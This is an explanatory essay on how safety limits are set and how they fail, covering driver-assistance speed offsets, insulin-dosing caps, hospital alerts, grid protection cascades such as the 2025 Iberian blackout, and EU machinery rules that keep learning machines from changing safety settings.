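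The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted further changes in 2026, sending a new version of the regulation for a vote in June and a supplement to the original text for a vote in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) shows that the supplement amends the paragraph on telling drivers about a gap below 2 seconds, and its list of amendments contains no change to the ban on default offsets. When China's representative asked whether evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, the chair of the drafting group answered that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies.

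### A setting that let cars roll through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla released a software update with a function called "rolling stop" to cars that were testing its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, explains how it worked. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, the car could continue at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first. All of these conditions had to hold:

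- The driver had the function enabled in the software's profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

These conditions resemble an interlock and probably removed much of the risk, but most of them depend on the car's own perception. A full stop protects a pedestrian the cameras have missed, because it gives the car more time to detect the person and gives the person time to see what the car is doing. The function removed that protection in exactly the cases where the car classified the junction as empty. The law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but a profile setting allowed the car to roll through at up to 5.6 mph.

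Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function, although it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with it. It planned to send the update to 53,822 vehicles from early February. The remedy removed the option for everyone, including in all later releases, instead of adding a warning or narrowing the conditions for its use.

Profiles have since come back in another form. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the driving modes that Tesla offers in the United States as Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and notes that the software there can exceed speed limits. A driver who sets a gap of 1.2 seconds knows what has changed, but one who picks "Hurry" may alter speed, gaps and lane changes at once and cannot tell from the name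 how close any of them now is to its limit. A manufacturer can let profiles change comfort settings freely while keeping every safety floor the same in all of them. A test engineer can check this by running the most aggressive profile against the limits for the mildest one.

### Speed limits that start from a wrong number

Tesla does not offer those modes in Europe. Its European software instead had a Speed Offset, the kind of standing instruction that Regulation 171 bars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the system in April 2026 under an EU procedure for technology that does not fit existing requirements. The procedure requires the applicant to show at least equivalent safety. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport regulator, reported that drivers could set the offset to as much as 50% above the detected limit. The car did not always drive that fast because it still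 adapted to the situation, and on motorways it could not exceed Finland's maximum of 120 km/h.

According to Traficom, the feature exists because the software sometimes fails to identify the limit correctly and would otherwise drive too slowly. Tesla also argues that a car strictly obeying the limit could disrupt traffic that doesn't. Traficom replies that the same tolerance enables intentional speeding, which is already very common in Finland. The Swedish Transport Administration wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the feature, according to a letter that Reuters obtained. ETSC (2026) argued that the offset breaches UN and EU rules. Officials in Estonia and Denmark, which had both allowed the system, pointed out that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed.

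In November 2026, RDW approved a cut in the maximum speed offset for Tesla's FSD from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the changes also require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and EU countries may vote on it on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

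The smaller offset is an improvement, but the cap is still a relative limit, set from the speed limit the car has identified. If that speed limit is wrong, the cap is wrong by the same amount.

| True limit (km/h) | Limit the car uses (km/h) | Cap with a 50% offset (km/h) | Cap with a 10% offset (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| 30 | 50 | 75 | 55 |

In the last row, the stricter rule still allows 55 km/h in a 30 zone, which is worse than the looser rule allows when the car has the right limit.

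A Belgian test suggests that this error was common. In July 2026, Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla about 400 km over three days with the system on. In Brussels, the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections and averaged 44 km/h in those sections, according to the group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). A car has 2.2 times as much kinetic energy at 44 km/h as at 30. Citing the World Health Organization, the group says a pedestrian hit at the higher speed is nearly six times as likely to die.

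The car displayed a wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 zones in the test, according to Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. In many cases it recognised the 30 sign but still displayed a limit of 50. Better sign recognition alone would therefore not solve the problem, because the fault seems to lie in how the software chooses between the signs it detects and some other source.

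The wrong display also weakens the driver's supervision, which regulators were relying on. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, said the driver "remains 100% responsible" and called the software a learning system that adapts over time, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). But a driver on an unfamiliar street checks the speed against the number on the screen, so if that number is wrong, the driver makes the same mistake as the software. A safety filter that reads the same faulty radar as the planner has the same weakness.

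Johanna.be is an advocacy group and its test was small, so the 55% figure may not hold for other cities. In September 2026, Tesla released its own study and concluded that cars using the system do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them. Both findings can be true, since traffic in a 30 zone often travels at 44. Johanna.be also found that the car was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

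The offset compensates for detection errors only when the car reads the speed limit too low. If the car reads 50 as 30, a large offset lets it keep up with traffic, but if it reads 30 as 50, the offset makes it exceed the real limit by even more. A safer baseline would be the lower of the two limits whenever the sign and the map disagree. The car would then sometimes drive too slowly where the map is outdated, but the driver could correct that each time with the accelerator.

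### The gaps that drivers choose

People may often choose the limit of a bounded range. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nowakowski, O'Connell and colleagues (2010) gave 16 drivers cars with the same gap settings as the Caltrans test cars. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, the drivers spent about 50% of their following time at the shortest setting of 1.1 seconds, 19% at 1.6 and 31% at 2.2. With the connected version, which offered shorter gaps, they spent 57% at the new minimum of 0.6 seconds, 24% at 0.7, 7% at 0.9 and 12% at 1.1.

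The average gap fell from about 1.5 seconds to 0.7 in the connected cars. Drivers chose 1.1 seconds half the time when it was the shortest setting, but only 12% of the time when it was the longest. This is partly because the connected cars responded faster, so a short gap felt safer. But it is also what one would expect if many drivers simply want the shortest gap available. Sixteen people are too few to show how a whole population would behave, and some of them preferred long gaps, but a designer who offers 0.6 seconds should assume it will be the most popular setting and test the car accordingly.

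The same figures show a problem with the notice in Regulation 171. About 69% of following time with ordinary cruise control was at a setting below 2 seconds, so most drivers would see the notice on most trips and learn to ignore it. To alert drivers to an unusual choice, a manufacturer could add a second message much closer to the floor, say at 1.2 seconds. It could also start every new car at a longer setting, so that drivers who never open the menu would keep the longer gap.

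### Insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day. A pump delivers a small continuous flow, called the basal rate and measured in units per hour, and the user adds larger doses for meals. Automated systems read a glucose sensor every few minutes and raise or lower the basal rate. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little leaves blood sugar high. Insulin needs differ widely between people, so a single fixed maximum would be too high to protect a small child or too low for a large adult.

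Some apps use guardrails, which are nested limits on each setting the user enters. LoopKit, the open-source code behind the Loop family of insulin apps, gives each setting an absolute range and a narrower recommended one. For the glucose level below which the app stops delivering insulin, the absolute range is 67 to 110 milligrams per decilitre and the recommended range is 74 to 80. The app warns the user about an entry of 70 and refuses an entry of 60. The recommended range is a soft limit and the absolute range is a hard one, so patients with unusual needs can go outside the recommended range, but the app still blocks extreme entries, including some typing errors.

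In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates automated dosing software through special controls, which are requirements for a class of medium-risk devices. The special controls for interoperable automated glycemic controllers, in section 862.1356 of the federal device rules, don't set a maximum dose, so the manufacturer chooses the limits and has to justify them. It must provide clinical data and a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely. It must also specify which sensors and pumps perform well enough to connect, show that therapy stays safe when the connection drops, and trace every hazard to a control that it has validated in the finished design.

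People who build their own systems have no such reviewer, and their limits are open to inspection. The open-source program oref0 calculates a new basal rate every few minutes and passes each one through a function that caps it. The cap is

$$R_{\max} = \min(M,\ 3H,\ 4C)$$

where $M$ is the maximum basal rate that the user has set, $H$ is the highest rate anywhere in the user's daily schedule and $C$ is the scheduled rate at the moment. The code replaces any higher rate with $R_{\max}$ and any negative rate with zero. The table uses a schedule of 0.6 units per hour at night, 1.3 around dawn and 1.0 in the afternoon.

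| Time | Cap if the user sets $M=5$ | Cap if the user sets $M=10$ | Cap if the user sets $M=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Dawn | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Raising $M$ from 5 to 10 changes nothing, because the other two terms are lower. Reducing it to 2 lowers the cap immediately. By changing $M$, the user can lower the cap freely but cannot raise it above a multiple of the scheduled rate. The cap matters most at night, since a sleeping person may not notice falling blood sugar, and the $4C$ term lowers it when the scheduled rate is low.

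The formula also protects against a calculation that is wrong by a factor of ten. At night, if the system commands 6.0 units per hour instead of 0.6, the formula would cap the rate at 2.4. It does much less against a mistake in the schedule. If the user types 13 instead of 1.3 for the dawn rate, $3H$ becomes 39 and $4C$ becomes 52, so only $M$ still limits the rate.

A cap on the rate doesn't limit the total. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, an hour at 3.9 units per hour instead of 1.3 lowers it by an extra 130, enough in theory to take a normal level to zero. So oref0 also limits how much insulin beyond the scheduled amount may be active in the body. That limit is zero until the user raises it. This default protects users better than a warning would, because somebody who installs the program and changes nothing gets the most cautious version.

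The multipliers 3 and 4 are only defaults, which the device's owner can change in a preferences file. By a strict definition, they therefore set a bounded range with a well-hidden control rather than a safety floor. That seems defensible here because the person who edits the file usually bears the risk, though a parent running the program for a child does not.

### Limits counted from a moving baseline

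Each multiple in the oref0 formula is based on a schedule that the user can change. Raising the schedule raises the cap, and this can happen in small steps that each look reasonable.

Suppose software may raise a dose or a speed by at most 20% above a baseline $B_0$. The user goes to the cap, and someone then records the new value as the baseline. After $n$ such resets the baseline and the limit are

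$$B_n = 1.2^n B_0, \qquad L_n = 1.2^{n+1} B_0$$

| Resets | Baseline, relative to the original | Limit, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.49 |

Four resets raise the accepted value to 2.07 times the original without breaking the 20% rule, and the software could then go to 2.49 times. A smaller percentage only slows this down. With a 5% cap, the baseline doubles after 15 resets, which would take less than four months if the software reset it weekly. The same thing can happen downwards. If a cruise control may go 10% below the driver's usual gap, four resets reduce a gap of 1.0 second to 0.66 seconds.

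A system that learns a driver's "usual" gap from all recent driving, including driving under its own control, resets the baseline every time it updates, even if nobody intends it to. When the driver accepts a slightly shorter gap, the software records that as the new usual gap.

Oref0's autotune feature shows how to avoid this, and how a user can defeat the protection. Autotune adjusts the basal schedule from recent glucose data, and by default it may go at most 20% above or 30% below the rates programmed into the pump. Running it every night does not create a ratchet, because each night's limit is based on the pump's rates, not the previous night's result. But if the user copies the tuned rates into the pump, later limits are based on those rates instead. After four rounds at the maximum, the night-time rate in the example would be 1.24 units per hour, and the $4C$ term would rise from 2.4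 to 4.98. $M$, which is 5, is the only term that has not moved, and it now has little effect at night.

The remedy is to add a second limit that counts from the original value:

$$L_n = \min(1.2\,B_n,\ 1.5\,B_0)$$

The first step can reach 1.2 and the second 1.44, but the user cannot go past 1.5, however often the baseline changes. The original value needs to be stored where the learning controller cannot overwrite it.

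Some baselines have to change. A teenager's insulin needs can rise sharply during puberty, and a permanent limit of 1.5 times their dose at age ten would cause harm. A person with the right authority should therefore be able to set a new $B_0$, recording the date and reason, but the software and anyone who merely accepts its suggestions should not.

### What people do with warnings

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate, and newer "smart" pumps contain a library of drugs with soft and hard dose limits. *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology on nurse medication administration performance in a simulated inpatient unit* (Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues, 2010) tested both kinds of limit with 24 nurses in a mock ward, where some drug orders contained planted errors. When a dose was beyond a hard limit, 75% of the nurses corrected the error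 with a smart pump, compared with 38% with a traditional pump, which had no limits. When the dose was beyond only a soft limit, the smart pump made no significant difference.

A hard limit in a drug library also works only when staff use the library. *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2005) found that staff bypassed the library for 25% of infusions. Nurses could program a rate directly, without any limits. Serious medication errors were no less common with the safety software on (2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days) than with it off (2.03).

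Warnings do no better when doctors prescribe by computer. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because systems often warn about interactions the doctor already knows about and has allowed for. But if a clinician sees 20 alerts a shift, works 20 shifts a month and meets one real danger, the alert for that danger comes among 399 needless ones.

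Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that was close to a hard limit in a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians, reported in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert to prevent a drug interaction*. The alert appeared when someone ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. However, the alert also caused harm that its designers had not foreseen. It delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, so the researchers ended the trial early.

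A hard limit should probably sit where hardly any legitimate request could fall, even though it will then catch only gross errors. In medicine, the typical gross error is a misplaced decimal point that multiplies a dose by ten. Suppose the usual rates for a drug run from 2 to 15 units an hour. A tenfold error on the lowest rate gives 20, so a hard limit of 18 catches it and blocks no usual rate. If the usual rates run from 1 to 20, a tenfold error on the lowest gives 10, which is a usual rate for other patients, so no single limit can catch it without blocking legitimate requests. The hospital then needs separate limits for children and adults, or for each ward, which is a form of personalization that tightens the limit.

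Outside medicine, Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022 shows what happens when the hard limit is missing. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 penalty notice, a trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but entered the figure in the wrong field and created a $444 billion order. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

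The trader had received a pop-up warning containing 711 messages, but the screen showed only 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest. UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million and criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The order was more than 7,600 times its intended size, so even a loose cap of 100 times the intended basket, or $5.8 billion, would have stopped it.

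## Checking that the limit does not cause failures in connected systems

A limit that protects one machine can endanger the machines around it. When a protective device disconnects a power plant, the rest of the grid has to replace its output, which pushes other equipment toward its own limits. If many of those limits are the same, one disconnection can trigger the rest. An unnecessary disconnection interrupts that plant's production, but on a strained grid it can also start a blackout. Grids provide the best evidence because they connect thousands of separately protected machines and official panels investigate their largest failures in detail.

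### Ten generators and one threshold

A grid's voltage depends partly on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the coils and capacitors connected to it. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby.

Suppose ten solar plants feed a line that normally runs at 400 kilovolts (kV). Each plant absorbs reactive power, so losing one raises the voltage by 2 kV. Each plant also has a relay that disconnects it when the voltage reaches a threshold that could damage its equipment. The table shows how many plants disconnect after a disturbance. The lowest threshold is 435 kV in every case.

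| Voltage after the disturbance (kV) | Plants lost, same threshold | Plants lost, thresholds 1 kV apart | Plants lost, thresholds 3 kV apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 434 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 435 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 437 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 439 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With identical thresholds, a 1 kV difference in voltage can determine whether nothing trips or everything does. Spacing the thresholds 1 kV apart doesn't help, because each trip raises the voltage by 2 kV and carries it past the next threshold. If each trip raises the voltage by $r$ and the thresholds are $s$ apart, then after $k$ trips the voltage is $V_0 + rk$ and the next threshold is $435 + sk$. The cascade can stop partway only if $s$ is larger than $r$.

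With a spacing of 3 kV, the last plant would have to withstand 462 kV. Delays can achieve the same result without such high voltages. For example, a disturbance might raise the voltage to 436 kV, and automatic equipment might lower it by 6 kV after 1.5 seconds. If all ten relays act immediately or after one second, every plant disconnects. If they all wait two seconds, the voltage returns to 430 kV before any of them acts, and no plant disconnects.

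Grid rules include ride-through requirements, which oblige equipment to stay connected through an abnormal voltage or frequency for a stated time and so restrict how early a protective limit may act. The protective limit has to be set between what the grid needs and what the equipment can survive. If no setting satisfies both, somebody has to buy tougher equipment or run the grid within a narrower range.

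Older rules in Germany required rooftop solar systems to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, just above the normal 50. By the early 2010s, if they had all disconnected at once on a sunny day, the European grid could have lost far more power than its 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve could replace. From 2012, the government required a large retrofit of these systems. Newer systems reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises.

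### North America, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Three high-voltage lines in Ohio had tripped after touching overgrown trees, and their power had shifted to other lines. Shortly after 4 p.m., a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, which had no fault. In its 2004 final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identified this disconnection as the start of the uncontrolled cascade, which ended about seven minutes later.

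The device was a distance relay, which divides the voltage on a line by the current to get the impedance. A short circuit makes the current jump and the voltage fall, so a low impedance normally indicates a fault, and its value shows roughly how far away the fault is. Many distance relays also have a "zone 3" setting, which reaches beyond the end of their own line as a backup in case the next line's protection fails. To detect faults that far away, the relay has to respond to higher impedances, which a heavily loaded line can also produce.

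For example, on a 345 kV line rated for 2,000 amperes, each wire is at about 199 kV relative to the ground. The table gives the current that would trip the line, assuming for simplicity that the relay acts only on the size of the impedance.

| Relay trips below (ohms) | Trip current at normal voltage (A) | Trip current at 85% voltage (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,490 | 2,116 |
| 56 | 3,557 | 3,023 |

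With the 80-ohm setting, a fall in voltage lowers the current at which the relay trips nearly to the rated current. Overloads and low voltage tend to occur together when a grid is in trouble, so the relay is most likely to trip on load instead of a fault when the line is most needed.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, responded with PRC-023, a standard on relay loadability, or how much load a line can carry before its relay trips it. Under its best-known criterion, a relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, calculated at 85% of normal voltage. In the example, that limit is 3,000 amperes, which the 56-ohm setting meets and the 80-ohm setting does not. The rule gives operators time to reduce an overload before the relay disconnects the line.

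The change can weaken the backup. If a relay measures 70 ohms during a short circuit on the next line, an 80-ohm setting would detect the fault but a 56-ohm setting would not. Engineers can recover much of this coverage with relays that also compare the timing of the voltage and current waves, which differs between ordinary load and a short circuit. Later changes elsewhere can also reduce the rule's margin. If an hourly, ambient-adjusted rating allows 10% more current than the seasonal rating, a limit set at 150% of the seasonal rating is only about 136% of the hourly one.

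### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel chaired by engineers from two unaffected operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the collapse was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Excess voltage caused it, but grid engineers had mostly prepared for voltages that were too low.

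Twice in the preceding half hour, power and voltage had swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped these oscillations by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power). Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that these measures also raised the voltage, partly because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so each of these plants that disconnected stopped absorbing it and pushed the voltage up further. For many years, Spain had required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability, according to the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025).

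ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists three large losses of generation, all at wind and solar plants.

| Time | Place | Generation lost (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 | 1,082 |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 | 2,010 |

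Plants in Spain were tripping on overvoltage before 12:33:18, while the transmission voltage was still below its permitted maximum of 435 kV. The panel found several kinds of settings that broke the requirements. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some generators were set to trip at voltages at which they had to stay connected, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that some of the instant trips relied on voltage measured away from the plant's connection to the grid. It counts at least ten trips that broke the requirements, while Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, counts at least nine. ENTSO-E's presentation doesn't identify the plants, and Bialek notes that the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the trips in the 928 MW group.

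Even correct settings might have left too little room between the grid's highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while the usual European maximum is 420 kV. Older generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV, and newer ones up to 440 kV. An older plant could therefore legally disconnect at a voltage that the operator was allowed to maintain. The two limits came from different rules, and each made sense to the people responsible for it.

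In announcing the report, Red Eléctrica stressed the incorrect trips and said that nothing attributable to the company caused the blackout. It pointed out that the grid's N-1 safety criterion covers any single failure, while the wrong disconnections amounted to at least nine, or N-9. But the panel also listed causes on the operator's side of the system, including reactors that staff had to switch by hand. And nine plants that disconnect at about the same voltage are, for planning purposes, close to a single failure.

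*The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026), a study for the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola, puts more weight on how the operator ran the grid. It simulated how much renewable generation the grid could lose before voltage went out of control. At Carmona, a substation near Seville, this margin was 1,268 MW. The losses in Granada and Badajoz were within it, but the loss of another 928 MW a second later took the total past it. Reversing the operator's switching of lines and reactors in the half hour before the blackout would have raised the margin to 2,964 MW. Connecting five gas-fired units in Andalusia, as the operator did two days later, would have raised it to 2,758 MW. Endesa and Iberdrola have an interest in this conclusion, just as Red Eléctrica has in its own. The two accounts are compatible, since correct settings matter more when a grid has little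 margin.

Automatic load shedding, Spain's last line of defence, also made things worse. As generation disappeared and the frequency fell, it cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Bialek explains that those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again. The system worked as designed, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. The investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

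### The normal-accident objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that failures interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Safety devices add parts and connections, so they can also cause accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article on redundancy. One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate installed as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, causing part of the fuel to melt.

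A simple model shows when an extra safeguard stops helping. Suppose each safeguard independently fails on one demand in ten, and each also has a one-in-1,000 chance of disabling all the others, for example by shorting out a shared power supply. With $n$ safeguards, the chance that protection fails is roughly

$$P(n) \approx 0.1^n + 0.001\,n$$

This gives a risk of 10.1% with one safeguard, 1.2% with two, 0.40% with three and 0.41% with four. The fourth safeguard introduces slightly more failures than it prevents. A designer who looked only at the first term would keep adding safeguards and, with four, would calculate a risk about 40 times too low. Sagan adds that people with many backups may take less care, because each expects another layer to catch a mistake.

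The Iberian blackout fits much of this description. Measures to reduce oscillations raised the voltage, and protection for individual plants spread the failure, all within 90 seconds. Bialek argues that engineers do not yet understand how thousands of software-controlled power converters behave together, and thinks more blackouts may follow.

Engineers reply that they can find and remove many such interactions in advance. In a coordination study, they list the protective devices in a system, with their thresholds and delays, and simulate which devices act first and how each action affects the others. Ride-through requirements stop devices from acting too early. Staged action replaces one large response with several small ones, as when a grid operator disconnects customers in blocks instead of all at once.

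This reply seems right for the parts of the 2025 blackout that investigators could explain. A table of thresholds would have revealed the incorrect settings and overlapping voltage ranges. According to Red Eléctrica, simulations by panel members from outside the company showed that the blackout would not have happened if several conventional plants had absorbed more reactive power. Portugal, where larger wind and solar plants help control voltage, had no trips until Spain's voltage surged. But a coordination study covers only the interactions someone thinks to simulate, and hardly anyone had studied a cascade driven by high voltage. Perrow's argument is therefore more persuasive as a warning about interactions nobody has listed than as proof that accidents are inevitable. It is also a reason to prefer removing a hazard or widening a margin over adding another active device.

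### What to check before fixing a limit

Checking for shared thresholds starts with a list of every device that responds to the same measurement, with its threshold, its delay and what the system loses when it acts. The designer then adds up the losses at each threshold and compares the total with what the rest of the system can absorb. If 1,500 MW would disconnect at 435 kV and the grid can absorb the loss of only 1,268 MW, the thresholds need to change even if every plant meets its own requirements. The list should use settings read from the installed devices, because in Spain the installed settings differed from the rules. It should also include small units, because rooftop solar systems that operators could not see also disconnected on overvoltage and added to the voltage rise. The panel recommends investigating every unexpected trip in normal operation, which is an easy way to find a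 wrong setting before it contributes to a serious failure.

Machines running the same software release often share the same threshold. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, explained afterwards that its cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm what to do at junctions where the lights were out. So many cars asked at once that replies came late, and cars blocked the streets while they waited. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, and testing a single car would not have shown the problem. The designer therefore has to simulate the whole fleet meeting the same condition in the same minute.

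Different thresholds don't help if the devices share a sensor or a connection. EPRI found that many Spanish renewable plants connected to the grid through collector substations owned by third parties, and that overvoltage protection disconnected these substations during the cascade. A plant behind one of them could have gone offline even if its own settings were perfect. A designer can trace each limit to the instrument, data feed and power supply it depends on, then check what happens to everything that shares one of them if it fails or reads 5% high.

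The next check starts just after a trip, when the protection has worked but the system is weaker. The designer removes the tripped unit from the model, redistributes its work and looks for the next limit the system would reach. The check has to cover the minutes after the trip as well as the first seconds. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line and that an unexpected loss of generation a couple of minutes later caused growing overloads.

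Restarting after a trip should also be tested. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local plants failed in 2025, and the panel recommends realistic restart tests every three years. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process. If restarting is slow or uncertain, each false trip does more harm, and the designer should account for that when choosing the threshold.

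Finally, the designer has to check whether stopping is safe, and for how long. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, so the plant needs electricity from diesel generators if the grid has failed too. An insulin pump can suspend delivery for an hour or two, but a user who goes many hours without insulin can become dangerously ill. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. Each limit also needs to specify what the system does after it stops, such as when the pump resumes or where the car pulls over. If no stopped state is safe for long, reducing output in steps is usually better than a single cut-off.

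## Meeting the legal requirements

In the Spanish blackout, some plants broke the rules, but the rules also had gaps. Anyone who sets a safety floor needs to know which parts of it the law fixes and which it leaves to the manufacturer.

Regulators can write the limit into the rule, as UN Regulation 157 does with its table of minimum following gaps. They can also have the manufacturer choose the limits and defend them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

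A minimum gap written into law doesn't change when a manufacturer has new evidence about its car, but a floor set under a safety case can. If the manufacturer decides that its car can always brake at 7 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² it assumed before, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives a minimum gap of 0.98 seconds at 100 km/h instead of 1.35. The manufacturer can then lower its floor if it convinces the assessor that the car still brakes at 7 m/s² with worn tyres and a full load. This is useful when the brakes really are better, but it makes the floor only as reliable as the braking figure and the assessor's check of it.

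EU law on machinery takes a middle course, in which the manufacturer picks the value and the law then locks it.

| Rule | Who chooses the value | What the law itself fixes |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Regulators | The minimum gap at each speed up to 60 km/h |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, in a risk assessment | The machine and its operators may not change the limit where a hazard could follow |
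| UN Regulation 185 | The manufacturer, in a safety case | The outcome, such as driving at least as safely as a competent and careful human |

### Limits that the machine and its operators may not change

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers products such as industrial robots and presses, but not cars, trains or aircraft. Its Annex III lists the safety requirements for design, and section 1.2.1 covers control systems.

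Point (d) of that section requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It also bars changes to settings or rules by the machine or by operators, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase", if those changes could lead to hazardous situations. A later list in the same section repeats the bar in stronger words, requiring the manufacturer to ensure that such changes "shall be prevented". This calls for a hard limit, so a warning in the manual or a pop-up that the operator can dismiss would not be enough.

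The regulation bars both the machine, as it learns, and its operators from changing the safety floor. It protects the floor much less from the manufacturer, which the bar doesn't cover and which can still issue an update with a different limit.

Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation's term for learning, have further requirements:

- The control system may not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
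- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- The risk assessment has to include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, when it sells the machine, from the way it intends the behaviour to evolve.

The movement space is the simplest of these to enforce, since a fence or a position sensor can do it. The task is harder to enforce because the manufacturer defines it. A definition as broad as "handle goods" excludes almost nothing, unlike "stack boxes of up to 10 kg on pallet B."

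Section 1.1.9 requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. A file of setpoints would normally count as critical data, so these requirements protect the stored limit.

Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the annex only requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. This exception would be a weak justification for a speed limit that can be changed, because engineers have known how to lock a stored number for decades.

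### What "could lead to hazardous situations" leaves open

The regulation defines risk in terms of a hazardous situation but doesn't define that term. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, describes a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. Read literally, that covers anyone standing beside a moving robot arm at any speed, and the word "could" specifies no probability. Almost every change would then be illegal, including harmless ones. A more workable reading is that the regulation prohibits only changes that raise the risk above the level accepted in the risk assessment, though this isn't stated in the text.

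For example, a manufacturer's risk assessment might limit a robot arm that stacks boxes next to workers to 250 millimetres per second whenever a person is within 1 metre.

| Change | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| The software finds a quicker route and stays under 250 mm/s | Allowed |
| An operator raises the limit to 400 mm/s | Barred |
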